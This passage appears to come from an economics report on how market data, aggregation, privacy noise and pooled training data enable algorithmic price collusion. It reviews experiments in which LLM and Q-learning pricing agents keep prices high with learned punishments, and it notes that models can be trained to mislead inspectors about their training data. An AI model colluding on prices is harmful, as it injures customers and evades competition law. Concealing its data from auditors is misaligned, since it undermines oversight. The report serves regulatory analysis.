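A delay mainly hinders monitoring. It does much less to hide facts that stay the same, such as which weeks are busy, how many customers leave after a price rise, or whether a rival usually matches a discount. If two-year-old records show that a rival always matches within a day, a seller can predict the response to its next cut without current data. The OECD similarly says that in stable markets, even historical data can reveal how competitors are likely to behave. A minimum age of 12 months, like the one in the RealPage settlement for some training data, would therefore block recent evidence of undercutting but leave much of this information available.

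Such knowledge can become outdated suddenly. The vitamin cartels predicted the steady growth of world demand but did not foresee a surge in Chinese vitamin C exports. Igami and Sugaya assume the members expected Chinese output to stay at the level they had last observed. In their simulations, the vitamin C cartel could have survived either the extra supply or the slowdown in demand after 1994, but not both. Similarly, a rival's pricing habits might remain stable for years and then change the day it installs a new AI model, while the seasonal pattern of demand stays the same.

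The formula cannot show how quickly old data loses its value, because it treats the market as constant. Calvano and colleagues compared programs with and without memory and found that access to past prices matters, but their comparison doesn't show how much delay would remove the benefit. A researcher could test this in a market like Lee's by showing agents their rivals' prices one round late, then 10, then 100, and recording the delay at which the agents' prices fall towards the competitive level. The researcher could test old training data separately by training agents on increasingly old records and then letting them set prices without seeing their rivals' current ones. If prices stayed high even with very old records, a longer minimum age for training data would do little to lower them.

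## How detailed the data is and what totals reveal

The lysine cartel of the early 1990s relied on firm-level figures. Producers of lysine, an amino acid added to livestock feed, negotiated prices privately with industrial buyers. No seller could see what the others charged, so the cartel agreed on quantities. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) list the worldwide quotas for 1992: 73,500 tons for Ajinomoto, 48,000 for ADM, 37,000 for Kyowa, 20,500 for Sewon and 6,000 for Cheil. The members checked on each other by comparing each firm's sales with its quota.

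Suppose ADM had sold 58,000 tons. If the other companies had seen sales figures for each company, they would have known who had oversold and by how much. If they had seen only a total of 195,000 tons instead of 185,000, they couldn't have told whether ADM had cheated, Kyowa had cheated, or demand had grown. Small members would have been even harder to catch, since Cheil could have doubled its sales and raised the total by only 3 percent.

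For this reason, authorities have long treated totals as much safer than firm-level data. The antitrust scholars Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield wrote in 1997 that "aggregating the data largely removes the value of information in facilitating collusion" (quoted in Awaya and Krishna, 2020, *Information exchange in cartels*). Economic theory seemed to support this view. In 1986, Radner, Myerson and Maskin studied partners who work together repeatedly but see only their joint result. Cooperation was much harder to sustain than when the partners could see each other's choices, because nobody could tell who had let the others down.

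### What is left after subtracting one's own sales

If a market has only two sellers, each can subtract its own sales from the total to get its rival's. Awaya and Krishna mention that, for this reason, Japan's competition authority refused to let the titanium sponge industry, which had only two firms, exchange even totals.

A total hides more when there are more sellers, but how much more depends on how steady their sales are. Suppose each rival's weekly sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 units (roughly, a typical week is 5 units above or below average), independently of the others. A seller that secretly cuts its price sells 20 more. Another seller subtracts its own sales from the total and is left with the combined sales of its n − 1 rivals. Chance variations partly cancel in a sum, so the noise grows only with the square root of the number of rivals. The signal-to-noise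 ratio, which compares the effect of cheating with the usual variation, is:

20 / (5 × √(n − 1))

The last column of the table shows the share of honest weeks that would raise a false alarm if the seller suspected cheating whenever its rivals' combined sales were more than 10 units above normal, assuming those sales vary along a bell curve. The seller would miss the same share of cheating weeks.

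| Sellers | Noise in the rivals' total | Signal-to-noise ratio | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 16% |
| 17 | 20 | 1 | 31% |

With seventeen sellers, one report is poor evidence of cheating. But if the cheater keeps its price low for sixteen weeks, the others can average sixteen reports. Averaging cuts the noise to a quarter and brings the ratio back to 4, which makes the average as clear as a single report with two sellers. Frequent reports can therefore expose a cheater despite aggregation, and the OECD warns more generally that aggregated data can still reveal individual firms' conduct if it comes out often enough.

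Because detection takes sixteen weeks, the cheater also earns extra profit for that long. Publishing seven daily totals instead of one weekly total would let the others start looking sooner, but it would not add evidence in this example, since each daily total would include only a seventh of the extra sales.

The example also assumes that the price cut attracts new customers. If the 20 units came evenly from the four other sellers in a five-seller market, each would lose 5. The seller doing the subtraction would then see its rivals' combined sales rise by only 5, and the ratio would be 0.5 instead of 2. The market total would not change, but a seller whose own sales had dropped could still use it to rule out a fall in demand.

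### When sellers need to know who cheated

A total can show that one of the sellers cut its price, but not which one. That is enough for the others to start a general price war, which punishes the cheater along with everyone else.

The cheater's identity matters more if the other sellers want to punish it alone, for example by trying to take its customers. It also matters when false alarms are common, because a general price war then hurts honest sellers. If seventeen sellers reacted to single reports, a price war would start in nearly a third of the weeks when no one cheated. Sellers could wait for more reports before reacting, but this would give a real cheater more time.

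### How a total can sustain near-perfect collusion

Awaya and Krishna built their model on George Stigler's idea of secret price cuts. In it, firms sell similar but not identical products and set prices repeatedly. Each firm's sales depend on all the firms' prices and on two kinds of luck, one affecting only that firm and the other the whole market.

At first, each firm sees only its own sales, so when they fall it cannot tell whether a rival cut its price or it was just bad luck. Awaya and Krishna identify conditions under which this uncertainty keeps the industry's profits low in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies where no firm would gain by changing only its own.

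In the model, a third party, such as a trade association, then publishes the firms' total sales. The firms still cannot see each other's prices or individual sales, but the same market now has an equilibrium with near-monopoly profits.

This works because the total usually varies much less than each firm's sales. In the worked example, adding more sellers made the total noisier because their sales varied independently. But if customers move between sellers at random, the sales one seller loses go to another, so the changes largely cancel in the total. Suppose there are five sellers whose sales each have a standard deviation of 5. If their sales are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about 11. If each pair has a correlation of −0.2, it is only 5, and a rise of 20 in the total is 4 times the standard deviation.

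A secret price cut therefore pushes the total above its normal range with high probability. The firms can't tell who was responsible, an obstacle the partners in Radner, Myerson and Maskin's model also faced. But if the total rarely rises that far by accident, the firms can threaten to punish everyone and seldom have to.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- A price cut must raise the total noticeably. If it only moves customers from one seller to another, the total stays the same.
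- The total must be steady. A cold winter or a building boom moves everyone's sales together and makes a price cut harder to spot. With a correlation of +0.2 in the five-seller example, the ratio would be about 1.3.
- The figures must be accurate, so cartels have to guard against false reports. A Swiss consulting firm audited the lysine makers' sales, and the makers of sorbates, a food preservative, checked their reports against government export figures.

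The model also shows only that such an equilibrium exists. Firms, or their agents, would still have to settle on the same prices and the same response to a suspicious total. In *Collusion and Information Exchange*, a survey of this research, Awaya (2019) argues that sharing either firm-level or total sales can be anticompetitive in some circumstances.

### Cartels that preferred totals

Some cartels shared only totals even when they could have shared more detail. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes how members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator, each secretly adding its own sales, so that they could see only the sum. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. The copper cartel had exchanged sales figures directly before it switched to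 totals from a statistical bureau. These cartels were already illegal, so they probably did not limit themselves to totals to comply with competition law.

Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that detailed data may have made cheating more tempting. More information helps a cartel catch cheaters and adjust its prices to the market, but it also helps a member pick the best moment to cheat. In the choline chloride cartel, European and North American producers agreed to stay out of each other's home markets. A producer can easily notice a foreign competitor entering its market, so it has little need for detailed sales data to police the deal. But the competitor could use the same data to see when demand was strong enough to make entering worthwhile. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model of divided markets, when firms can see each other's sales and prices more precisely, they must be more patient to sustain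 the deal.

The real-world evidence for this explanation is limited, mainly to case histories and what Sugaya and Wolitzky call a weak statistical link between dividing markets and sharing only coarse data. Their result doesn't mean that detailed data is safe in a market that all the sellers share, where a cartel's main difficulty is detecting price cuts. But it does mean that a rule allowing only totals could occasionally give a cartel the arrangement it would have chosen for itself.

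### Five contributors and a 25 percent cap

The 1996 US safety zone required at least five contributors to each statistic, with none accounting for more than 25 percent. The lysine makers would have met the first condition but not the second, since Ajinomoto had about 40 percent of the combined quota and ADM had 26 percent.

Five equal sellers would pass both tests. Yet in the worked example, each would get a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 from one report and 4 from four. In the version where their sales are negatively correlated, one report would be enough. The safety zone's three-month age limit would delay detection but not prevent it. The thresholds make it harder to work out a particular firm's figures, but the firms in Awaya and Krishna's model can collude without doing that.

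The comparison is inexact because the safety zone covered surveys of prices and pay, while the model concerns total sales. But average prices can also reveal a price cut, as the European Commission warned. If one of five sellers cuts its price by 30 percent, a simple average falls by 6 percent. The other sellers would notice that in a market where the average normally moves by 1 percent.

Counting contributors can also overstate the protection when several of them use the same software. Suppose five hotels contribute to an average and one vendor's pricing agent can see three hotels' records. The agent can subtract those three and get the average for the other two. If it has four hotels' records, it can work out the fifth hotel's price exactly. A threshold for AI agents should therefore count only contributors whose data the recipient doesn't already have.

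Geographic limits have a similar weakness. The RealPage settlement restricts some models to statewide effects, but a statewide figure would hide little about a product that only two firms sell there.

### Recovering detail from several totals

A statistic that looks safe by itself may reveal a firm's data when someone combines it with other statistics. Statisticians call this reconstruction. It often takes only simple arithmetic, which an agent that can run code could repeat whenever it gets a new figure.

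The easiest method is to subtract the total for one group from the total for an overlapping group. Suppose a data service reports that the average room price is €150 across a town's six hotels and €140 across the five without a swimming pool. The six prices add up to €900 and the five to €700, so the hotel with the pool charges €200. Both averages have at least five contributors, and no hotel has more than 20 percent of the weight in either.

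A recipient can also compare releases over time. If a hotel closes for repairs in March and the town's total falls from 12,000 room nights to 9,500, the hotel probably sells about 2,500. Seasonal changes make this a rough estimate, but records from earlier years would improve it.

Public data can help a company work out individual rivals' prices from an average. Suppose a hotel receives the average price its two rivals charged, weighted by rooms sold, and can use a booking site to estimate how many rooms each sold. In the first week the rivals sell equal numbers and the average is €110. In the second week the first rival sells three times as many as the second, and the average is €105. If neither changed its price, the two averages fit only one pair of prices, €100 for the first rival and €120 for the second. With more rivals, the hotel would need more weeks in which their shares of sales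 differed.

The OECD expects large language models to make it cheaper to extract useful information about competitors from regulatory filings, earnings calls and the trade press. A total that conceals each firm's sales today could therefore reveal one firm's sales once a competitor publishes its annual report, so an authority that checks whether a total is safe would have to repeat the check.

### Adding measurable noise

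Another way to protect a total is to add a random number to it before release. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, provides a way to measure the protection. It requires that adding or removing any one record should barely change the probability of any published result. Formally, for every pair of datasets A and B that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results:

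P(result in S, using A) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, using B)

In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. One record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 when ε = 1. Unlike a rule requiring a minimum number of contributors, this guarantee holds whatever other data the recipient has.

A common method draws the random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale equals the most that one record can change the total, divided by ε, so the protection depends heavily on what counts as a record. If each record is the sale of one unit, then with ε = 1 the added noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4. This hides whether a particular sale took place, but a cheater's 20 extra sales remain visible. The formal guarantee weakens too, because for 20 records the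 permitted factor is e^20, or nearly 500 million, which gives no real protection.

The publisher can choose to protect more than one sale. The table compares different choices for the five-seller example, with ε = 1 and one report.

| What the guarantee protects | Standard deviation of added noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One sale | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| A change of 20 units in one firm's sales | 28 | 0.67 |
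| All of one firm's sales, up to 100 units | 141 | 0.14 |

Adding enough noise to protect a whole firm hides the price cut but may make the total too inaccurate to use. If the five sellers average 50 units each, the true total is 250, and noise of 141 leaves little of use for planning. The method works better with hundreds of firms, because the noise stays the same while the total grows. With only five sellers, a total accurate enough to be useful may also reveal cheating.

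Noise also has to increase with the number of releases, because recipients can average it out across them. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of separate releases add up, so sixteen reports at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 16. Keeping the combined value at 1 would require sixteen times as much noise in every report. The publisher can set one limit on combined ε to cover both detail and frequency, but each additional planned release makes the published totals less useful.

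The same definition can apply to a trained model instead of a published total. A developer could guarantee that no single sale noticeably affects the model and still leave a firm's strategy visible in it. If a retailer cuts its prices every Friday, thousands of its records contain that pattern, so removing one record barely changes the model.

Noise also does little to prevent common understanding. If every seller receives the same noisy average price, they can all treat it as the going rate, even if it is a few percent off.

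### How well the data predicts a rival's conduct

The OECD suggests asking whether aggregated data permits "sufficiently precise inference" about rivals, but it doesn't say how precise is sufficient. A more measurable question is how much the data improves a recipient's prediction of one rival's conduct, compared with a prediction based on everything the recipient already has.

In the worked example, a seller that doesn't know the total can estimate one rival's weekly sales with a typical error of 5 units. If it receives the total, the error falls to zero with two sellers, 4.3 with five and 4.8 with seventeen. As expected, the total is safer to share when more firms contribute to it.

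With five sellers, the total improves the estimate for any one rival by only about 13 percent, but a few reports can still reveal that somebody is cheating. Awaya and Krishna's result depends on this kind of detection, so a test should also measure how much the data helps a recipient tell whether any of its rivals has cut its price.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) connects this kind of accuracy to collusion. In its model, each of two sellers has a monitoring precision, which is 1 if the seller sees its rival's price perfectly and lower if its data is limited or noisy. How patient a seller must be to keep colluding depends on how well its rival can monitor it.

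A simple calculation with the profits from the detection formula (15 for undercutting, 12 for coordinating and 10 for competing) shows the size of the effect. Suppose rivals detect a price cut with probability r each period, never raise a false alarm, and compete forever once they detect one. Coordination can then last if the discount factor d satisfies:

d ≥ 3 / (3 + 2r)

If rivals have a 10 percent chance of detecting a cut, d must be at least 0.94. This minimum falls to 0.75 at a 50 percent chance and 0.60 at 100 percent. More than half of the fall comes between 10 and 50 percent, so data can make collusion much easier even if rivals still miss half of all cuts.

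## Market data that agents see while they run

Competition authorities worry most about nonpublic data, but agents can also coordinate using prices that anyone can see, as Norway's grocers did with their price hunters. Limiting agents' access to nonpublic data may therefore achieve little if they can still see their rivals' posted prices.

Posted prices are more useful for detecting a rival's price cuts when customers actually pay those prices. Danish concrete plants learned little from each other's list prices because the discounts were secret. Petrol stations and online shops usually sell at the price they display, so the display gives rivals the figure they most need to detect a price cut.

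The simulated markets in the experiments below work like the online shop. Each program sees at most its rivals' prices and its own results, never its rivals' sales or plans. A ban on nonpublic competitor data would not remove any of the data these programs used.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020 used Q-learning, a method in which each program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, here the prices that both sellers charged in the last round, and each column is a price the program could charge next. Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profits discounted. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

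The program usually charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. Sometimes it tries another price at random, and it experiments less as time goes on. After each round it updates only the entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − a) × old entry + a × (profit + d × best entry in the next row)

Here d is the discount factor and a is the learning rate, which sets how much weight the latest round gets. Suppose a is 0.15, d is 0.95, and each seller earns 12 a round while both charge a high price, as in the detection example. If the entry for staying at the high price is 200, one more round raises it to 0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × (12 + 0.95 × 200) = 200.3. It would take hundreds more rounds to approach its final value of 240, which is 12 / (1 − 0.95). These programs learn slowly because they have thousands of such entries to fill in.

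Calvano and colleagues put two pricing programs in a market where each unit costs 1.00, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The programs kept prices above the competitive level. To see how, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, a punishment nobody had programmed, and then both prices gradually went back up.

In 2021 the same team published a study of programs that monitor each other imperfectly. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), these programs also kept prices high with punishments that faded over several rounds.

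Stephanie Assad and three co-authors (2024) looked for a similar effect at petrol stations in Germany. The OECD reports that pricing algorithms raised margins there only in local markets where more than one competing station had adopted them. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, put the increase at about 15 percent. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations that adopted it alone, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. But Assad and colleagues could not see what the algorithms had learned, and prices can be high even when algorithms don't punish rivals for cutting theirs.

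### High prices without punishment

Q-learning programs can also get stuck at a high price by accident. Suppose every entry in both tables starts at zero, and both programs happen to try the high price in each of the first few rounds. The first time they repeat it, the entry for staying there becomes 0.15 × 12 = 1.8. The entry for undercutting is still zero, because neither program has tried it. If the programs then stop experimenting, they charge the high price forever, even though undercutting would have earned 15 in the next round.

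In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved that this can happen with any number of independent Q-learning sellers. The proof guarantees only a tiny minimum probability, at most about 1 in 50,000 with two sellers and 15 prices, but the true probability could be much higher. Sellers can also get stuck at the competitive price by the same kind of accident. When sellers experiment for longer, this kind of ignorance is less likely, and any high prices that remain depend more on learned punishment.

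Hiding rivals' prices would not obviously prevent such a lock-in, which happens because the programs never tried undercutting. More data might even help. Chica and colleagues cite work by John Asker and co-authors, whose programs priced competitively when they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Those updates require calculating what each price would have earned, which generally means knowing what the rival charged.

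In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. When each program used its rival's price to evaluate all its own options, prices reached the competitive range within 10,000 rounds. Markets without such programs took a median of about 600,000 rounds.

High prices can also arise when one seller ignores its rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller whose program learns to earn at least as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. A second seller then picks its prices at random from a fixed distribution.

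Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and customers will pay up to $10 for it and buy from the cheaper seller. The second seller charges $4 half the time and $10 the other half. The learning program could charge $3.99 and always make the sale, or charge $9.99 and make the sale half the time, earning about $5 on average. It learns to charge $9.99. Customers then pay about $7 on average, although competition would push the price close to zero. The second seller makes no threats and needs no data about its rival while it is running.

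### Language models that see posted prices

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4, in the same market. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent saw both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. Fish and colleagues prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or price wars or revealing that the competitor was also a program.

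The researchers tried two wordings, with 21 runs each. In one, they told the agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the other, they reminded the agents that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the profitability wording, sometimes above the monopoly price. With the undercutting reminder, the average price was 1.69, which gives a price index of about 0.5.

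Agents with either wording said yes in all 20 trials when asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, so the reminder did not teach them anything new. It apparently changed what they paid attention to. Adding an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones barely changed the average price.

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to an early round of the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

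The punishments look weak. Under the profitability wording, when one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was about 1 cent lower in the next round. If the first agent kept its price down, the same estimates imply that the other would eventually lower its price by about 2 cents. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.61. The other would end up at about 1.76, and the undercutter would earn 0.35 a round instead of 0.33. The estimates come from ordinary price movements, so a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. But the agents may have been avoiding a price war that would never have happened, much like Q-learning programs that never learn that undercutting is profitable.

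In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Over 21 runs with the profitability wording, the average price was 1.79:

index = (1.79 − 1.47) / (1.92 − 1.47) = 0.71

The median price of 1.72 gives a lower index, 0.56. Average profit was 27.19 per seller, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the profit index is only 0.43. If every seller had charged exactly the average price of 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5. Prices must therefore have varied a good deal, and the average price overstates how consistently the sellers coordinated.

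### Hiding one agent's view of its rival

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* examines competing agents that differ from one another, including in the data they see. In its detection model, coordination lasts only if both sellers are patient enough, and a seller needs more patience when its rival monitors it poorly. Taking data away from just one seller can therefore break coordination.

The model allows only two prices, a high one and the competitive one, and assumes that sellers compete forever once either detects a cut. The experiments drop both assumptions. They use the same market as before, and the agents run on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The prompt gives each agent its cost, its own results, its last pricing plan and, normally, its rival's prices for up to 100 rounds. Patient agents have a discount factor of 0.95, while impatient agents have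 a discount factor of zero and so should care only about the current round. Each pairing had ten runs. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

| Pairing | Average price | Lift above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
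| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | About 0% |

Removing one agent's data on its rival reduced the price increase by about two thirds. In a typical run, the agent without the data set a price of 1.60 and kept it there. The other agent first tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled on 1.55 to win more customers.

The restricted agent couldn't see any of its rival's prices, past or present, while the other agent kept its full history. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when both agents lose the data, or when the data is only older or aggregated. The restricted agent also still had some information about its rival's prices. Demand had no random variation, so if the agent kept its own price steady, any drop in its sales meant that its rival had cut its price.

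The paper presents this result as support for the US government's case against RealPage. The support is indirect, because the agent lost access to posted prices, while the case concerned landlords' nonpublic data.

The researchers repeated the main tests with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, using five runs each. They also tried telling the agents to avoid collusion, without telling them how.

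| Pairing | Usual prompt | With anti-collusion instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one impatient | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Two patient, one without its rival's prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Taking data from one agent lowered the average price again, but only to 2.09, still above the monopoly price of 1.92. The restriction may even have helped the sellers. Two sellers that both charge 2.31 lose so many customers that they earn only 0.24 each, while at 2.09 they earn 0.32 each. Restricting data can do little for customers when agents charge more than the monopoly price.

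The anti-collusion instruction had a much larger effect, but it mostly pushed prices far below the competitive level. At a price of 1.04, each seller earns only about a tenth of its competitive profit. A firm would therefore have a strong reason to remove the instruction, and a regulator would struggle to check that it was still there.

### Different programs and more sellers

In further tests with the DeepSeek model, pairing a patient language-model agent with a Q-learning program prevented stable coordination. The researchers first trained the Q-learning programs against each other, then paired each one with a language-model agent. The agent tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices. Prices were 2 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning, and 8 percent above when it was still learning. These figures use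 the lower of the two prices in the last round, so they understate the average.

A difference in model size did not have the same effect. When a 32-billion-parameter agent faced one with 14 billion parameters, the lift was still 21 percent. They took 458 rounds to converge instead of 195, because the smaller model experimented more before it followed the larger one's steadier prices. Agents of unequal capability can therefore still coordinate, at least when their models are closely related.

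The paper also tested three, four and five patient agents, but it measured all their prices against the two-seller competitive price. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so the table shows lifts recalculated from the paper's demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported lift | Recalculated lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
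| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three agents reached the monopoly price of 2.00, perhaps because it is also a round number that stands out. Five agents did not converge within 1,000 rounds, and their figure is again the lowest price in the last round. Having more sellers made coordination harder, but prices with four or five sellers were further above the competitive level than the reported increases suggest.

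### Why losing data can raise prices

Restricting one seller's access to market data weakened competition in Australia, according to the OECD's summary of a 2025 study by David Byrne and colleagues. A petrol retailer lost access to a platform on which it and its rivals had been sharing prices at high frequency, and margins rose. The retailer could no longer respond as closely to its rivals, which in effect committed it to higher prices.

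Suppose that in the two-seller market from the experiments, seller A can't see its rival's price and stays at 1.60. If seller B considers only the current round, its best reply is 1.53, and it has no reason to go lower while A stays at 1.60. If A could see B's price and reasoned the same way, it would cut to 1.50, B would cut again, and both prices would eventually fall to 1.47.

| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
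|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A can't see B's price | 1.60 | 1.53 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Both coordinate | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When one DeepSeek agent couldn't see its rival's prices, the two agents charged 1.60 and 1.55, which is close to the middle row. One seller held its price and the other undercut it slightly. The agents' remaining 7 percent lift may therefore have had nothing to do with coordination.

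This also explains how both results can hold. Taking data from one seller can lower prices to the price in the middle row if the sellers were coordinating at 1.80, or raise them to it if they were already competing at 1.47. The Australian result would make sense if the retailers had been competing fairly hard while they all had the feed.

An authority that restricts one firm's data should therefore find out whether the firm's rivals keep theirs, and how strongly they were competing before the restriction. Restricting one software vendor could have the same problem if competing sellers use another vendor's tool. Restricting every seller avoids this problem, but it removes information sellers need to match a genuine discount.

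### Hiding rivals' prices from every seller

Bichler and colleagues come closest to testing a restriction on everyone. They started with two language-model agents that set a new price every round and could see the history of previous rounds, including each other's prices. These agents kept prices high even when all customers bought from the cheapest seller.

The researchers then changed the design piece by piece in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Asking agents for probabilities over possible prices instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the detailed history with a summary had the largest individual effects, and together they lowered prices substantially. With full histories and visible prices, 96–99 percent of the agents' notes discussed the rival's behaviour, compared with 3–6 percent when histories were summarised and prices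 were hidden.

This is better evidence for restricting data than the test that withheld it from one agent. The evidence is still rough because each version had only five runs and the results varied widely. The summaries also combined data across rounds rather than across sellers, so they differ from the industry averages that competition law treats as safer.

Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that saw its rival's prices with one that did not. The first could set a high price, and the second then learned from its own sales to charge a little less. The roles are the reverse of those in the DeepSeek test, but in both, prices could stay high even though only one agent saw the other's prices.

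### Public data when watching costs almost nothing

The OECD points out that automated collection now lets rivals respond to posted prices within minutes. Calling a price "public" is therefore a poor guide to whether a rival's agent can use it to detect and punish a discount.

Customers can't shop around with figures that only sellers receive, which is a good reason to treat private exchanges more strictly. But even when prices are public, a seller gains almost nothing from offering a lower price if shoppers take a day to find it and a rival's agent matches it in five minutes. A better test for public data would compare how quickly customers and rivals respond.

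AI agents may make customers faster too. The OECD expects that agents working for shoppers could search and compare offers, and negotiate privately with sellers. If a shop gave one buyer's agent a discount in a private chat, competitors could not collect that price from a web page. Sellers would then be unable to see each other's discounts, much as in the Danish concrete market before the newsletter.

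## Training data pooled from competitors or written by other models

Hiding rivals' prices from an agent doesn't remove what its model learned about them in training. Suppose five hotels in a town give a vendor their booking records, including the private rates they negotiate with companies, and the vendor trains a pricing model on those records. The model might then reveal to the other hotels how one of them sets its prices, for example that the hotel by the station cuts its corporate rate whenever it is a third empty.

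The shared records could also lead the hotels to make the same mistakes. If the records overstate what pensioners are willing to pay, all five hotels will quote them too much, and none will attract them with a lower price. This can happen even if no one can extract any facts about a rival from the model. Limits on how recent and detailed the data is can make such facts harder to extract, but they may do little to prevent shared errors.

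### What a trained model retains

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorisation from generalisation. Learning that rooms cost more on Saturdays is generalisation, while retaining that one hotel charged €187 on 14 March is memorisation. The paper measures memorisation as how much the model shortens the description of a record, beyond what general knowledge of the subject would save.

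In one study, GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. They completely memorised datasets that fit within this capacity. Once the data exceeded it, they retained less about each record and began to generalise.

Competitors' pooled data can be small by this standard. If the five hotels each record a nightly corporate rate for four room types, together they produce 7,300 figures a year, or 73,000 bits at 10 bits each. The smallest model that Morris and colleagues tested had about 80,000 weights and could hold roughly 340,000 bits. But their results imply that for a large language model trained on trillions of words, a standard test could not tell whether an average record was in the training data. They removed duplicates before training, so a record that appears many times might still be detectable.

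Forecasting models are closer to pricing software. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, 2025) trained such models on electricity use from 20 households or brain recordings from 20 patients, then tried to work out from each model whose data it had been trained on. A model tends to forecast a series better if it was trained on that series, so the researchers trained 64 imitation models, some with a given contributor's records and some without, and checked which group the original model resembled.

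On the brain recordings, several versions of this attack identified every contributor to one type of model with no false alarms. The attacks worked less well on electricity use data, which is less distinctive, and better with fewer contributors. But the attacker already had the contributor's records and learned only that the model had trained on them. A hotel could not discover a rival's rates this way, though it might confirm that the rival supplies data to the same vendor.

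People can also learn about a dataset as a whole without recovering any record from it. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models, which means they trained existing models further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The dataset contained 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, and they set the share of female patients at 30, 50 or 70 percent. To estimate that share from the model, they had it write thousands of new conversations and counted how many had female patients.

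With Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the estimates were off by about one percentage point when the model was trained on whole conversations. When it was trained only to produce the doctors' replies, the average errors ranged from 6 to 24 points. The same method might reveal how many of a hotel's bookings were discounted. Huang and colleagues give the example of a company that would rather not reveal it mainly serves low-income customers.

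A vendor could hide such proportions without removing the data. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) did so in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* by training the finished model to produce a different mix of outputs. An inspector who looked only at the outputs might then misjudge what was in the training data.

Inspectors can also mistake a good guess for memorisation. A model that correctly names a rival's €99 rate may have learned only that many room rates end in 9. To tell the two apart, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's success on its training text with its success on similar text it has never seen. OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, was asked to complete Wikipedia passages with the correct next 10 tokens (words or parts of words). Its success rate on unseen passages was about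 24 percent of its rate on training passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction.

A model may have memorised a record even if nobody has managed to extract it. Cooper and colleagues found that, for some book passages, a 1 in 10^27 chance of the model producing the passage was high enough to indicate memorisation, although nobody could query the model often enough to see this happen. So if a vendor's model has never output a competitor's price, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised one.

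### Whether training counts as aggregation

Training a model on several firms' data combines the data, as a total or an average does, but the model can give a different answer for each set of inputs rather than a single figure. Some of those inputs may single out one firm.

Suppose that when occupancy falls by one percentage point, four of the hotels cut their corporate rate by €1 and the fifth cuts it by €6. If their records are otherwise similar, a simple model that learns one response for all five will learn the average cut of €2, which is aggregation in the usual sense. If the model also receives each hotel's name, it can learn the fifth hotel's €6 cut. Deleting the names may not prevent this, because the fifth hotel might be the only one with more than 200 rooms or the only one near the airport.

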